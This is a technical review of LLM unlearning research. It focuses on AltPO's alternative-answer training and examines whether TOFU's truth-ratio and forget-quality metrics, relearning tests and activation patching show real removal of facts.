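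If training makes both the made-up answer and the true answer less likely, other replies must become more likely. In an experiment with a small Qwen model, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) left the model's most likely reply out of both the preferred and the rejected set. DPO made the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted reply also became more likely. In unlearning, this would be a problem if the omitted reply were a rewording of the true answer, which may already be likely in a model trained on the fact. Training against the true answer will often make its rewordings less likely too, so this is a risk to check for rather than a predictable result. It would do no harm if a different invented occupation became more likely.

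The check takes little extra computation because the training program already computes both log-probabilities and can record them separately. If the alternatives are losing probability, a developer could add an NLL term for them or discard those most similar to the old answer. Razin and colleagues tried both when training a model to refuse unsafe requests. Displacement had cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented such drops better than adding the NLL term.

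### The retain-set term

Mekala and colleagues added the retain term, w · NLL(y′ | x′), to every loss they tested except plain gradient ascent. While the model assigns a retained answer a high probability, the term's gradient is small. If unlearning lowers that probability, the gradient grows and counteracts the drop. The term also becomes relatively stronger late in training, as the gradient from the forget set shrinks.

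Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain term from 0 to 5 with NPO on the 10% split of TOFU. Model utility rose steadily. Forget quality also rose until the weight reached 2, then fell as it approached 5. They suggest that training on retained answers preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a model trained only on the retained data would. If the weight is too high, the model isn't trained strongly enough to forget. AltPO's alternative answers already supply suitable sentence patterns, so it may need the retain term less for fluency. But it still needs something to stop the model from inventing facts about people outside the forget set.

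The best weight depends on how much the model must forget. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 to remove half of TOFU with NPO, and a weight of 12 to remove 90%.

### The training recipe

For the 10% split, Mekala and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. Combine each of the 2,000 alternatives with its question and old answer. This makes the dataset five times as large.
2. Shuffle the entries, so that the alternatives to one question may fall in different training steps.
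3. For each batch, add randomly chosen examples from the retain set, compute L_AltPO and update the weights with AdamW, a standard optimizer. Raise the learning rate gradually during the first epoch, or pass through the data.
4. Stop after two epochs and evaluate the final model.

AltPO training takes roughly as much computation as the other methods. It makes two passes over 2,000 entries, while the others make ten passes over the original 400 questions, so each processes 4,000 entries in total. Mekala and colleagues therefore describe the computation as equal, but AltPO processes both an alternative and the old answer for every entry, while NPO processes only the old answer. The 2,000 alternatives must also be generated. With batches of 32, the size that Zhang and colleagues used on TOFU, the AltPO run would take only 125 updates.

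Because the average covers five alternatives, training pushes the old answer down more strongly than it pushes any one alternative up. At the start, an epoch over the enlarged dataset pushes the old answer down five times and each distinct alternative up once. The alternatives also share a limited total probability, so they cannot all become highly likely.

Mekala and colleagues searched for the best settings of AltPO and of its rivals. Dorna and colleagues later did the same for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a somewhat different range for β:

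| Setting | Mekala and colleagues | Dorna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 |
| β | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Retain weight w | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Combinations | 36 | 27 |

The push weakens at very different rates across the ranges for β. At 0.01, it stays strong for hundreds of nats, while at 0.5 it falls to a tenth of its initial strength after 6 nats.

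The two groups also chose the best combination differently. Mekala and colleagues used a score that rewards little loss of model utility and high forget quality, which can only be measured with a retain-only model. Dorna and colleagues used only measures that don't require such a model, which were how much of the forget set the unlearned model could still reproduce and how well it performed otherwise. Their procedure is closer to what a developer could do in practice, but without a retain-only model for comparison, it can favour settings that make the old answer far less likely than it would be for a model that had never seen it.

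## How is forgetting measured, and does the measure favour this method?

TOFU's test of forgetting depends on how much probability a model assigns to false answers compared with the true one. Alternative-answer training makes false answers more probable, so it could improve a model's score without removing the fact.

### The truth ratio

Long answers have low probabilities whatever their content. If every token has a probability of 0.6, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.006 and a 20-token answer about 0.00004. To make them comparable, Maini and colleagues adjust for the number of tokens, |a|:

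s(a) = p(a | x)^(1/|a|).

This gives 0.6 for both answers. The truth ratio for a question x is then

R = [s(b₁) + … + s(b₅)] / [5 · s(c)],

where b₁ to b₅ are TOFU's perturbed answers and c is its paraphrase of the true answer. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth. The table shows invented values for one question:

| Model | Average score of perturbed answers | Score of true answer | Truth ratio |
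|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Retain-only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| After heavy training on false answers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |

These scores are per-token averages, so modest differences between them mean large differences in the probability of whole answers. For 10-token answers, a ratio of 0.2 means the true answer is about ten million times as likely as a typical false one. At 0.8 it is about nine times as likely, and at 2.0 the false answer is about a thousand times as likely as the true one.

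Papers differ on how to average the scores of the perturbed answers. Maini and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, as do *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) and Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. *GUARD*, *Replay What Matters* (2026) and *GROM* (2026) use the geometric mean. The choice matters when one false answer is much more likely than the rest. If one perturbed answer scores 0.50 and four others score 0.025 each, the arithmetic mean is 0.12 and the geometric mean is about 0.045. If the true answer scores 0.60, the truth ratio is 0.2 with the arithmetic mean and 0.08 with the geometric mean. Training on an alternative answer that happened to match one perturbed answer could produce this imbalance, and it would raise the arithmetic version much more.

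### Forget quality

Forget quality compares the truth ratios of two models over the whole forget set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. Compute R for each forget-set question with the unlearned model, and again with the retain-only model.
2. For each model, draw a curve showing the share of questions with a ratio at or below each value.
3. Find the largest vertical gap, D, between the two curves.
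4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality.

Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio because raw probabilities can differ even between two retain-only models trained with different random seeds. They compared the ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because it also responds to differences in shape, while a t-test compares only averages. On the 10% split, the test easily distinguished a retain-only model from one trained on everything, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. When they trained Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the same 90% of the data, the test found no significant difference between the two models' ratios on that data, with a p-value of 0.90.

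Statisticians conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that two samples come from different distributions. Zhang and colleagues and Mekala and colleagues therefore count a forget quality above 0.05 as success. Strictly, a high value means only that the test failed to tell the models apart, which happens more easily when there are few questions. For two sets of n ratios, a standard approximation is

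p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²).

| TOFU split | Questions | Forget quality if D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

Forget quality is not comparable across splits, because the same gap passes comfortably on the smallest split and fails badly on the largest. Before any unlearning, Mekala and colleagues' model scored about 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the 1% split and 2 × 10⁻²⁰ on the 10% split, although by the approximation the gap was larger on the 1% split (nearly 0.5) than on the 10% split (less than 0.4).

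Differences between p-values above the threshold also mean little, because p-values of 0.3 and 0.7 are about equally likely if two models really have the same distribution of ratios. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because the measure was so sensitive and its values were often too low to compare clearly.

The test also does not account for which ratio belongs to which question. If a retain-only model had ratios of 0.8 and 1.4 on two questions and the unlearned model had 1.4 and 0.8, the test would treat the two models as identical.

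### Too much forgetting lowers the score

Suppose every question had the truth ratios in the first table. The model before unlearning would have a ratio of 0.2 and the retain-only model 0.8, so the gap D would be 1, its maximum, and forget quality would be close to zero. After heavy training on false answers, every ratio would be 2.0, which would again give a gap of 1 and a forget quality close to zero. Training that moved the ratios steadily from 0.2 to 2.0 would first raise forget quality and then lower it.

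*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* illustrates why the target is the retain-only model and not indifference between true and false answers. One of its two unlearned models had more ratios close to 1. The other had more extreme ratios, as the retain-only model did, and had the higher forget quality.

Some software also reports a simpler average for the forget set. *GROM* says the evaluation code averages min(R, 1/R), which is highest when R is 1. This gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 for the three models in the first table, so it penalizes overshooting too. But it is a poor substitute for forget quality, because a model with a ratio of exactly 1 would score higher than the retain-only model.

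### Model utility

A badly damaged model can pass the forget-quality test. Block and colleagues tried RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set, on the 5% split with Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model scored 0.53 for forget quality, but its replies about the retained authors shared almost no words with the correct answers (an overlap of 0.04 out of 1). Researchers therefore report model utility alongside forget quality.

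Model utility combines three measurements on each of three sets of questions: the retain set, the real authors and the world facts.

- **Probability** is the length-adjusted score s of the correct answer. For real authors and world facts, it is the correct answer's share of the total probability of several options.
- **ROUGE-L recall** is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the same order.
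- **The truth ratio** enters as max(0, 1 − R), so that a preference for the truth scores higher.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so it drops sharply if any one of them is low. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

Block and colleagues consider model utility unreliable because it can rise above the original model's score without any improvement in the replies. In their tests on the 10% split, it rose from 0.64 for the original model to 0.70 after unlearning with UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions with the old answer's tokens made less likely. Yet word overlap, measured by ROUGE, fell slightly on the retain set and on real authors. They prefer a harmonic mean of the three ROUGE scores alone, which fell from 0.95 to 0.93 in the same test.

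### The circularity worry

AltPO and TOFU use similar instructions to have a language model rewrite true answers with different facts, so some of AltPO's alternatives are likely to match TOFU's perturbed answers. If one of TOFU's perturbed answers made Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father a dentist, as one of AltPO's alternatives does, training on that alternative would directly raise the numerator of the truth ratio. Even without an exact match, training on several invented occupations could make other occupations more likely.

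Part of this effect cancels out because the perturbed answers copy the wording of the paraphrased true answer. Training that makes this wording more likely raises both the numerator and the denominator, so only the words that state the fact can change the ratio much.

Those words could still produce the right ratio without the model forgetting anything. In the first table, the model starts with a score of 0.12 for the false answers and 0.60 for the true one. If the model learned the false answers well enough to raise their score to 0.48, and the true answer's score stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.8, the same as for the retain-only model. Yet a 10-token true answer would still have a probability of about six in a thousand, compared with about one in a million for the retain-only model.

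If a developer trained a model on the perturbed answers, a high forget quality would not be evidence of forgetting. Mekala and colleagues avoided this by having a model write new alternatives. To test the metrics, Dorna and colleagues also needed models trained on false answers, and they had Llama 3.1 405B write a separate set.

Researchers can also fit their results to the test by using forget quality to choose which model to report. *Distribution Preference Optimization* reports results from the epoch with the highest forget quality, and Block and colleagues prioritized forget quality when tuning each method. If a model's ratios rise from too low to too high during training, choosing the best epoch selects the point when they are in the right range. This kind of selection can benefit any unlearning method, however, and Mekala and colleagues evaluated only the final model of each run.

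The best reply to the circularity worry is that, to pass on forget quality, a method has to reproduce the retain-only model's whole distribution of truth ratios, including on questions where that model happens to favour the truth, so simply raising the ratios is not enough. Mekala and colleagues make a similar case for preferring TOFU to RWKU, where a lower score for remembered facts always counts as better and nobody knows how low a model without the knowledge would score.

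They also trained a model on the alternatives without any penalty for the old answer. Its forget quality on the 10% split rose only from 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the approximation above, the gap D shrank by only about an eighth. This suggests that making false answers more likely is not enough to pass. In the same tests, NPO, which uses no false answers, came close to AltPO's forget quality.

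These results rule out the simplest version of the worry. The alternatives might still help AltPO's score once training has also made the old answer less likely. A researcher could test this by scoring the same models against new perturbed answers that share no facts with the alternatives.

### Changing the reference answer

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that forget quality also depends heavily on the wording of the true answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, used gradient ascent to remove 1% of its fictional authors, and calculated forget quality twice, first with the usual paraphrase of the true answer and then with the original answer. They report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so a perfect score is 0 and the 0.05 threshold is about −1.3.

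| Model | True answer used | Log of forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Paraphrase | −20.73 |
| After unlearning | Paraphrase | −5.03 |
| After unlearning | Original wording | −31.05 |

When scored with the paraphrase, the model appears to have improved by more than 15 orders of magnitude. But it still gave word-for-word answers to questions about the forgotten authors, including one about an author whose father was a florist and mother a game developer. When scored with the original wording, it did worse than the starting model did with the paraphrase.

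The experiment shows that an improvement in forget quality can be misleading. However, it does not show that a model can recite the forget set and pass, because a forget quality of −5.03 is still far below the threshold.

The published numbers also seem to contain an error. The 1% split has 40 questions, so the lowest base-10 logarithm the exact test can give is about −22.7, when the two sets of 40 ratios do not overlap at all. The reported value is −31.05. Cho and colleagues may have used natural logarithms or more questions. The model would fail the test in either case, and its recited answers are enough to show that it had not forgotten.

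As an alternative they propose FADE, which has no fixed reference answers. It draws 100 replies to each question from both the unlearned and the retain-only model and measures how likely each model finds the other's replies:

FADE = E_r[log(p_r / p_u)] + E_u[log(p_u / p_r)],

where p_r and p_u are the probabilities that the retain-only and unlearned models give to a reply, and E_r and E_u are averages over replies from each. A score of zero means that the models behave identically. Since training chance makes even retain-only models differ, the researchers compared several of them to find a realistic target.

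None of the five methods they tested reached that target on any TOFU split, and gradient ascent moved the model further from it. Inverted Hinge Loss had nearly perfect forget quality and good model utility on the 10% split. Yet when Cho and colleagues asked what Hsiao's father did, the most likely reply from the model trained with it was the word "the" repeated, while retain-only models favoured occupations such as videographer and dermatologist.

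FADE would be a good test of alternative-answer training because it uses no perturbed answers that the alternatives could resemble. Cho and colleagues did not include AltPO. They attribute the failures they saw in other methods to broken text and to refusals that a retain-only model would be unlikely to give, and AltPO's alternatives should reduce both. But FADE would also penalize a model that assigned its invented answers a much higher or lower probability than a retain-only model would.

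### Eight methods and ten metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics before using them to compare unlearning methods. They trained 60 small models based on Llama-3.2-1B. Half were trained on the facts in the 10% forget set, presented as the original questions and answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. The other half were not trained on these facts, but some were trained on false answers or celebrity biographies instead. For each metric, the researchers calculated how often a model trained on the facts scored higher than one that was not. They call this the metric's faithfulness, and a faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than chance.

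The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness of the 12 metrics, at 0.95, compared with 0.79 for ROUGE. The false answers in some of the training data evidently did not distort it much. However, the models trained on false answers had never learned the true ones, so this result does not show that the truth ratio can detect a fact that a model still knows after later training on false answers.

The researchers then checked whether about 400 unlearned models kept their scores after two kinds of change. In one test, they reduced the precision of the weights to four bits per number. In the other, they trained the models on the forget set again for one epoch, and lowered a metric's rating if its score recovered faster than it did for retain-only models. A quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there and the metric had failed to detect it.

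| Metric | Faithfulness | Four-bit storage | Retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Extraction strength depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. The truth ratio had a weak result under retraining, so a good truth ratio is limited evidence of permanent removal.

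To compare eight unlearning methods on the 10% split, Dorna and colleagues combined ten metrics into three scores:

- **Forgetting** combines the three metrics in the table with the probability of a paraphrased true answer. A higher score means less remaining knowledge.
- **Privacy** combines four membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's confidence whether it trained on a text. A method scores well if the attacks give similar results for its model and a retain-only one.
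- **Utility** combines TOFU's model utility with a measure of whether replies about forgotten authors are fluent.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. In the table, IdkNLL and IdkDPO are forms of refusal training, and GradDiff is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
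| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

SimNPO came first, and AltPO tied with IdkNLL and NPO for fourth place. AltPO fell behind almost entirely because of its privacy score. Its forgetting score was twice the retain-only model's, which suggests that it had made the old answers much less likely than they would be for a model that had never seen them. An attacker can notice this too. The alternative answers probably did not cause the low privacy score, because NPO and IdkDPO had the same score without using any. All three methods lower the probability of the old answer relative to the starting model.

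When Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the score, AltPO rose to second place with 0.76 and SimNPO fell to sixth with 0.49. GradDiff came first with 0.87, although it had the worst privacy score. By the same formula, a model trained only on the retained data, which is the ideal that unlearning aims for, would score about 0.47. The formula rewards excessive forgetting, since it ranks this ideal model below most of the methods.

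The researchers used this same combination of forgetting and utility to choose each method's settings, which probably hurt AltPO in the main ranking. AltPO might have ranked higher with a gentler setting, and other researchers can check this because Dorna and colleagues have released their unlearned models. The researchers chose SimNPO's settings the same way, so they would have picked a harsher one if it had scored better. SimNPO's closeness to the retain-only model therefore depends partly on which settings they tried.

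## Does training on new answers remove the old one?

A model may stop saying an old answer, stop finding it probable, or stop holding it in its weights. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim about the old answer | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model no longer says it | Replies to forget-set questions |
| The model no longer gives it a high probability | Probabilities close to those of a retain-only model |
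| The weights no longer hold it | Failed attempts to recover it by further training, or measurements inside the network |

Suppose a model gives "actor" a probability of 0.5 as the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and "civil engineer" 0.3. If it always picks the most likely answer, it will never say "civil engineer", but it still gives that answer a far higher probability than a model never trained on facts about her would. Another model might give "civil engineer" a very low probability, yet a little retraining could still bring the fact back. Forget quality tests only the probabilities, not which answer the model gives or whether retraining can recover the old one.

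### AltPO without its penalty

Mekala and colleagues tested how much of AltPO's effect comes from the new answers and how much from the penalty on the old answer. They unlearned the 10% split of TOFU from Llama-2-7B with several losses. The table also gives the approximate gap D between each model's truth ratios and the retain-only model's. With 400 questions, a model passes if D is below about 0.10.

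| Training on the forget set | Penalty on the old answer | Forget quality | Gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.34 |
| NLL on alternatives | None | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 |
| Preference loss without the rejected answer | None | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.26 |
| NLL on alternatives minus NLL on the old answer | Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Full AltPO | Fades as the margin grows | 0.74 | 0.05 |

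The model passed with either form of the penalty, but at least three quarters of the original gap remained without one. The two versions with a penalty differ by only about 0.03 in D, so the case for AltPO's fading penalty rests more on the quality of the replies than on forgetting. Model utility was between 0.61 and 0.63 for all four losses, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the penalty's effect on forgetting.

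Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with the real public figures in RWKU, whom models learn about during pretraining. They measured how often a model still answered questions about these people correctly, so their result is evidence about its outputs.

| Method | Penalty on the old answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Training on false text only | None | 0.62 | 0.65 |
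| DPO with false answers preferred | Yes | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| AltPO | Yes | 0.28 | 0.28 |

After training on false text alone, both models still gave the true answer more than 60% of the time. Accuracy on unrelated questions also fell under every method, so some of the drop in true answers reflects general damage. But on Llama-3-8B, AltPO and training on false text damaged unrelated knowledge about equally, so general damage can't explain why AltPO removed so many more of the targeted answers.

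### Why the old answer stays probable

A language model chooses an answer one word at a time, and training on an alternative changes only the choices that the alternative contains. The true answer about Hsiao's parents begins by calling them "distinguished", while one of the alternatives calls them "unique". Here are some invented probabilities for the true answer:

| Choice | Before | After training on alternatives | Retain-only model |
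|---|---|---|---|
| Call the parents "distinguished" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Then make the father a civil engineer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The model has learned to start its answer differently, so it rarely reaches the father's occupation in the old sentence. When it does, it gives "civil engineer" the same probability as before, because none of the alternative answers trained it on what follows "distinguished". In a real network, the training would also change this probability to some extent, but the loss doesn't require this.

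This would also explain why forget quality barely moved. A change in how the model tends to begin its answers mostly cancels out of the truth ratio, leaving the comparison between "civil engineer" and other occupations, which training did little to change.

When an alternative does share the old answer's opening, the old fact competes directly with the new one, but the pressure on the old fact soon weakens. Each training step on the alternative lowers the old word's score in proportion to that word's probability, q, so the pressure is strong at q = 0.95 and slight at q = 0.05. A penalty on the old word lowers its score in proportion to 1 − q. At q = 0.05, the penalty lowers the score 19 times as much as the alternative does, before AltPO's fading weight reduces both. The difference matters because a model might already have stopped producing the old word at q = 0.05, while a retain-only model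 might give it a probability of 0.01.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem more generally. Let S be the total probability of all replies that don't express the unwanted knowledge. The probability of any reply r that does express it is then

p(r) = (1 − S) · p(r | the reply expresses the knowledge).

Unlearning can raise S without changing the second factor. In the example, S rises from about 0.1 to 0.95, which makes the old answer 18 times less likely but doesn't change what the model would say if it returned to the subject. Later training on related text can lower S and bring the old answer back, even if the text doesn't contain that answer. The analysis concerns suppression methods and facts learned by fine-tuning, but the formula holds for any model.

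### AltPO beside NPO and refusal training

Mekala and colleagues compared full AltPO with NPO and with refusal training, which used DPO with a stock refusal as the preferred answer. The table shows averages over three runs and, for forget quality, the spread between runs. Before unlearning, model utility was 0.62 for Llama-2-7B and 0.58 for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Model and split | Score | NPO | Refusal training | AltPO |
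|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | Forget quality | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| | Model utility | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | Forget quality | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
| | Model utility | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | Forget quality | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.26 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
| | Model utility | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | Forget quality | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.009 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.31 |
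| | Model utility | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

On Llama-2-7B, all three methods averaged above 0.05 on every split. AltPO's lead over NPO on the two larger splits is smaller than the variation between AltPO's runs. Its clearest advantage is on the 1% split, where only AltPO preserved the original utility. These results are good evidence that AltPO makes the old answers about as probable as they would be for a retain-only model, but not that it does so better than NPO.

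The result on Llama-3.2-3B is weaker. AltPO lost a little utility, and its forget quality varied widely between runs. It still passed on average, as did NPO, but refusal training failed.

In August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, using the OpenUnlearning software and a starting model they had fine-tuned themselves. On the 10% split, AltPO had a forget quality of 0.994 and a model utility of 0.495. Forget quality was 0.942 for NPO and 0.984 for SimNPO. The large gap between AltPO and NPO on this model had disappeared, so it probably came from the earlier study's settings rather than a lasting difference between the methods. On the 1% split, where AltPO's forget quality was 0.919, Gupta and colleagues could still elicit much of the forgotten content from the model.

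### Matching a retain-only model's outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when an unlearned model's outputs almost perfectly match those of a model trained only on the data to be kept. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

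When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They saw the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

The copies behaved alike before relearning, so the difference must come from the weights that the bilingual model kept from its earlier training. AltPO also starts from a model that knows the forget set and adjusts its outputs, so even a perfect forget quality score would not show that the facts were gone from the weights. However, Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data. A single fact about an author's father leaves a much smaller trace, which may be easier to remove.

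### Do facts come back after retraining?

In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether facts stay in the weights after a model trains on random incorrect answers. Their test works like this:

1. Choose facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups.
2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on the correct answers to four groups.
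4. Test it on the fifth group.

Retraining can't teach the model the facts in the fifth group, because they don't follow from the others. If the model answers those questions correctly again, it must have had the information all along. This avoids a weakness of ordinary relearning tests, where researchers can't easily tell recovered knowledge from new knowledge because they retrain the model on the same facts they ask about.

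Their main measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

They tested three methods on Llama-3-8B: training on incorrect answers, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and RMU. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on historical dates, academic knowledge and hazardous topics, all of which the model had learned in pretraining.

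Guessing somewhat inflates the 88% recovery rate. The questions have four options, so a model with no knowledge would get about 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of about 62%, which is still roughly four fifths of the original accuracy above chance.

Training on incorrect answers reduced accuracy less than the other two methods, much as training on false text alone did in the later tests by Ye and colleagues. A high recovery rate for this method therefore also doesn't mean that everything had disappeared and then returned. Restricting the training to the words that state the year made no significant difference.

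Deeb and Roger did not test a method like AltPO, which combines false answers with a penalty on the old one. But they did test gradient ascent, which penalizes the old answer directly, and it also left at least 88% recoverable. A penalty enough to pass TOFU's test of probabilities may therefore do little to remove a pretrained fact from the weights.

The results were very different for facts the model had only just learned. The researchers invented names, assigned each a random birth year, and fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning. The recovery rate was under 35% after unlearning with either incorrect answers or gradient ascent, but it stayed high with RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of them would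 get.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the test misses fine-tuned facts. The researchers trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can find hidden birthdays. It could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts are gone than a high rate is that they remain.

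The birthday result comes from a single dataset and has already changed once. In an earlier version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the researchers could recover the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for both training on incorrect answers and gradient ascent.

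### What this means for evidence from TOFU

The model learns about TOFU's fictitious writers only in fine-tuning, so facts about them are more like the invented birthdays than like facts learned in pretraining, such as those about the King of Spain. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They recommend testing on pretrained facts because their own birthday data made some methods look more robust than they were.

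Newer work on models that handle both images and text supports the same conclusion. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first epoch, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

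They also offer a mathematical reason. Let γ be the amount by which a model's score on the unwanted knowledge must fall. For pretrained knowledge, they prove that the loss on other knowledge is at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K,

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants and the assumptions of the proof make the whole expression positive. When the second term is small, doubling the required forgetting roughly quadruples the minimum damage. For fine-tuned knowledge, no damage is necessary, because a developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. That option is less helpful on TOFU than it sounds. The model learned about the retained authors in the same fine-tuning, so going back would erase them too.

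The difference in these comparisons could come from how often a fact appeared in the training data rather than the stage at which the model learned it, because the pretrained facts were mostly famous and recur throughout that data, while the fine-tuned facts were obscure. None of the comparisons directly tests pretrained facts about obscure private people, the case that TOFU is meant to imitate. But a model trains on a great deal more text after seeing a document in the middle of pretraining, whereas TOFU's biographies are the last thing it trains on before unlearning.

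Other features of TOFU make its results harder to interpret in both directions:

- Models tend to lose recently learned material whenever they train on something else. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, warns that this ordinary forgetting may account for some of the apparent success on fine-tuned facts.
- TOFU's forget and retain sets resemble each other. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that training on the retained authors can improve answers about the forgotten ones, even in a model that never saw them. When a fact "returns" after retraining on TOFU, the model may have just learned to guess it.

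### Looking for the old answer inside the network

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, looked for remaining knowledge on TOFU without any retraining. At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses. The researchers copied activations from one model into another to see whether they still carried a fact:

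1. Give the fully trained model a question with its true answer, and record the log-probability of the words that state the fact.
2. Replace its activations at one layer with those of the retain-only model on the same text. The log-probability falls by an amount d₁, because these activations lack the fact.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model, and call the fall d₂.
4. Repeat for every layer, and keep those where d₁ is above 0.05.

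The score for the question is

Σ min(max(d₂, 0), d₁) / Σ d₁,

with both sums taken over the remaining layers. It is 1 if the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the retain-only model's, and 0 if they carry the fact as well as ever. In one example, the fact was that an author writes historical fiction, and the unlearned model had gone through refusal training. At layer 13, d₁ was 1.30 and d₂ only 0.30. The whole question scored 0.21, so most of the fact was still there.

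As a check, the researchers scored a model that had never seen half of the forget set, and it got about 0.50. They also found that a cutoff of 0.77 best separated models trained on the forgotten facts from models that weren't. They then scored eight unlearning methods on the 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| Refusal training with a penalty on the old answer | 0.69 |
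| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.52 |
| Refusal training without a penalty | 0.25 |

AltPO is above the cutoff, and only UNDIAL scored higher. The two forms of refusal training differ mainly in the penalty, and the large gap between their scores suggests that training on a new answer alone leaves the old one intact inside the network too. The researchers did not test alternative answers without a penalty, which would be a more direct comparison.

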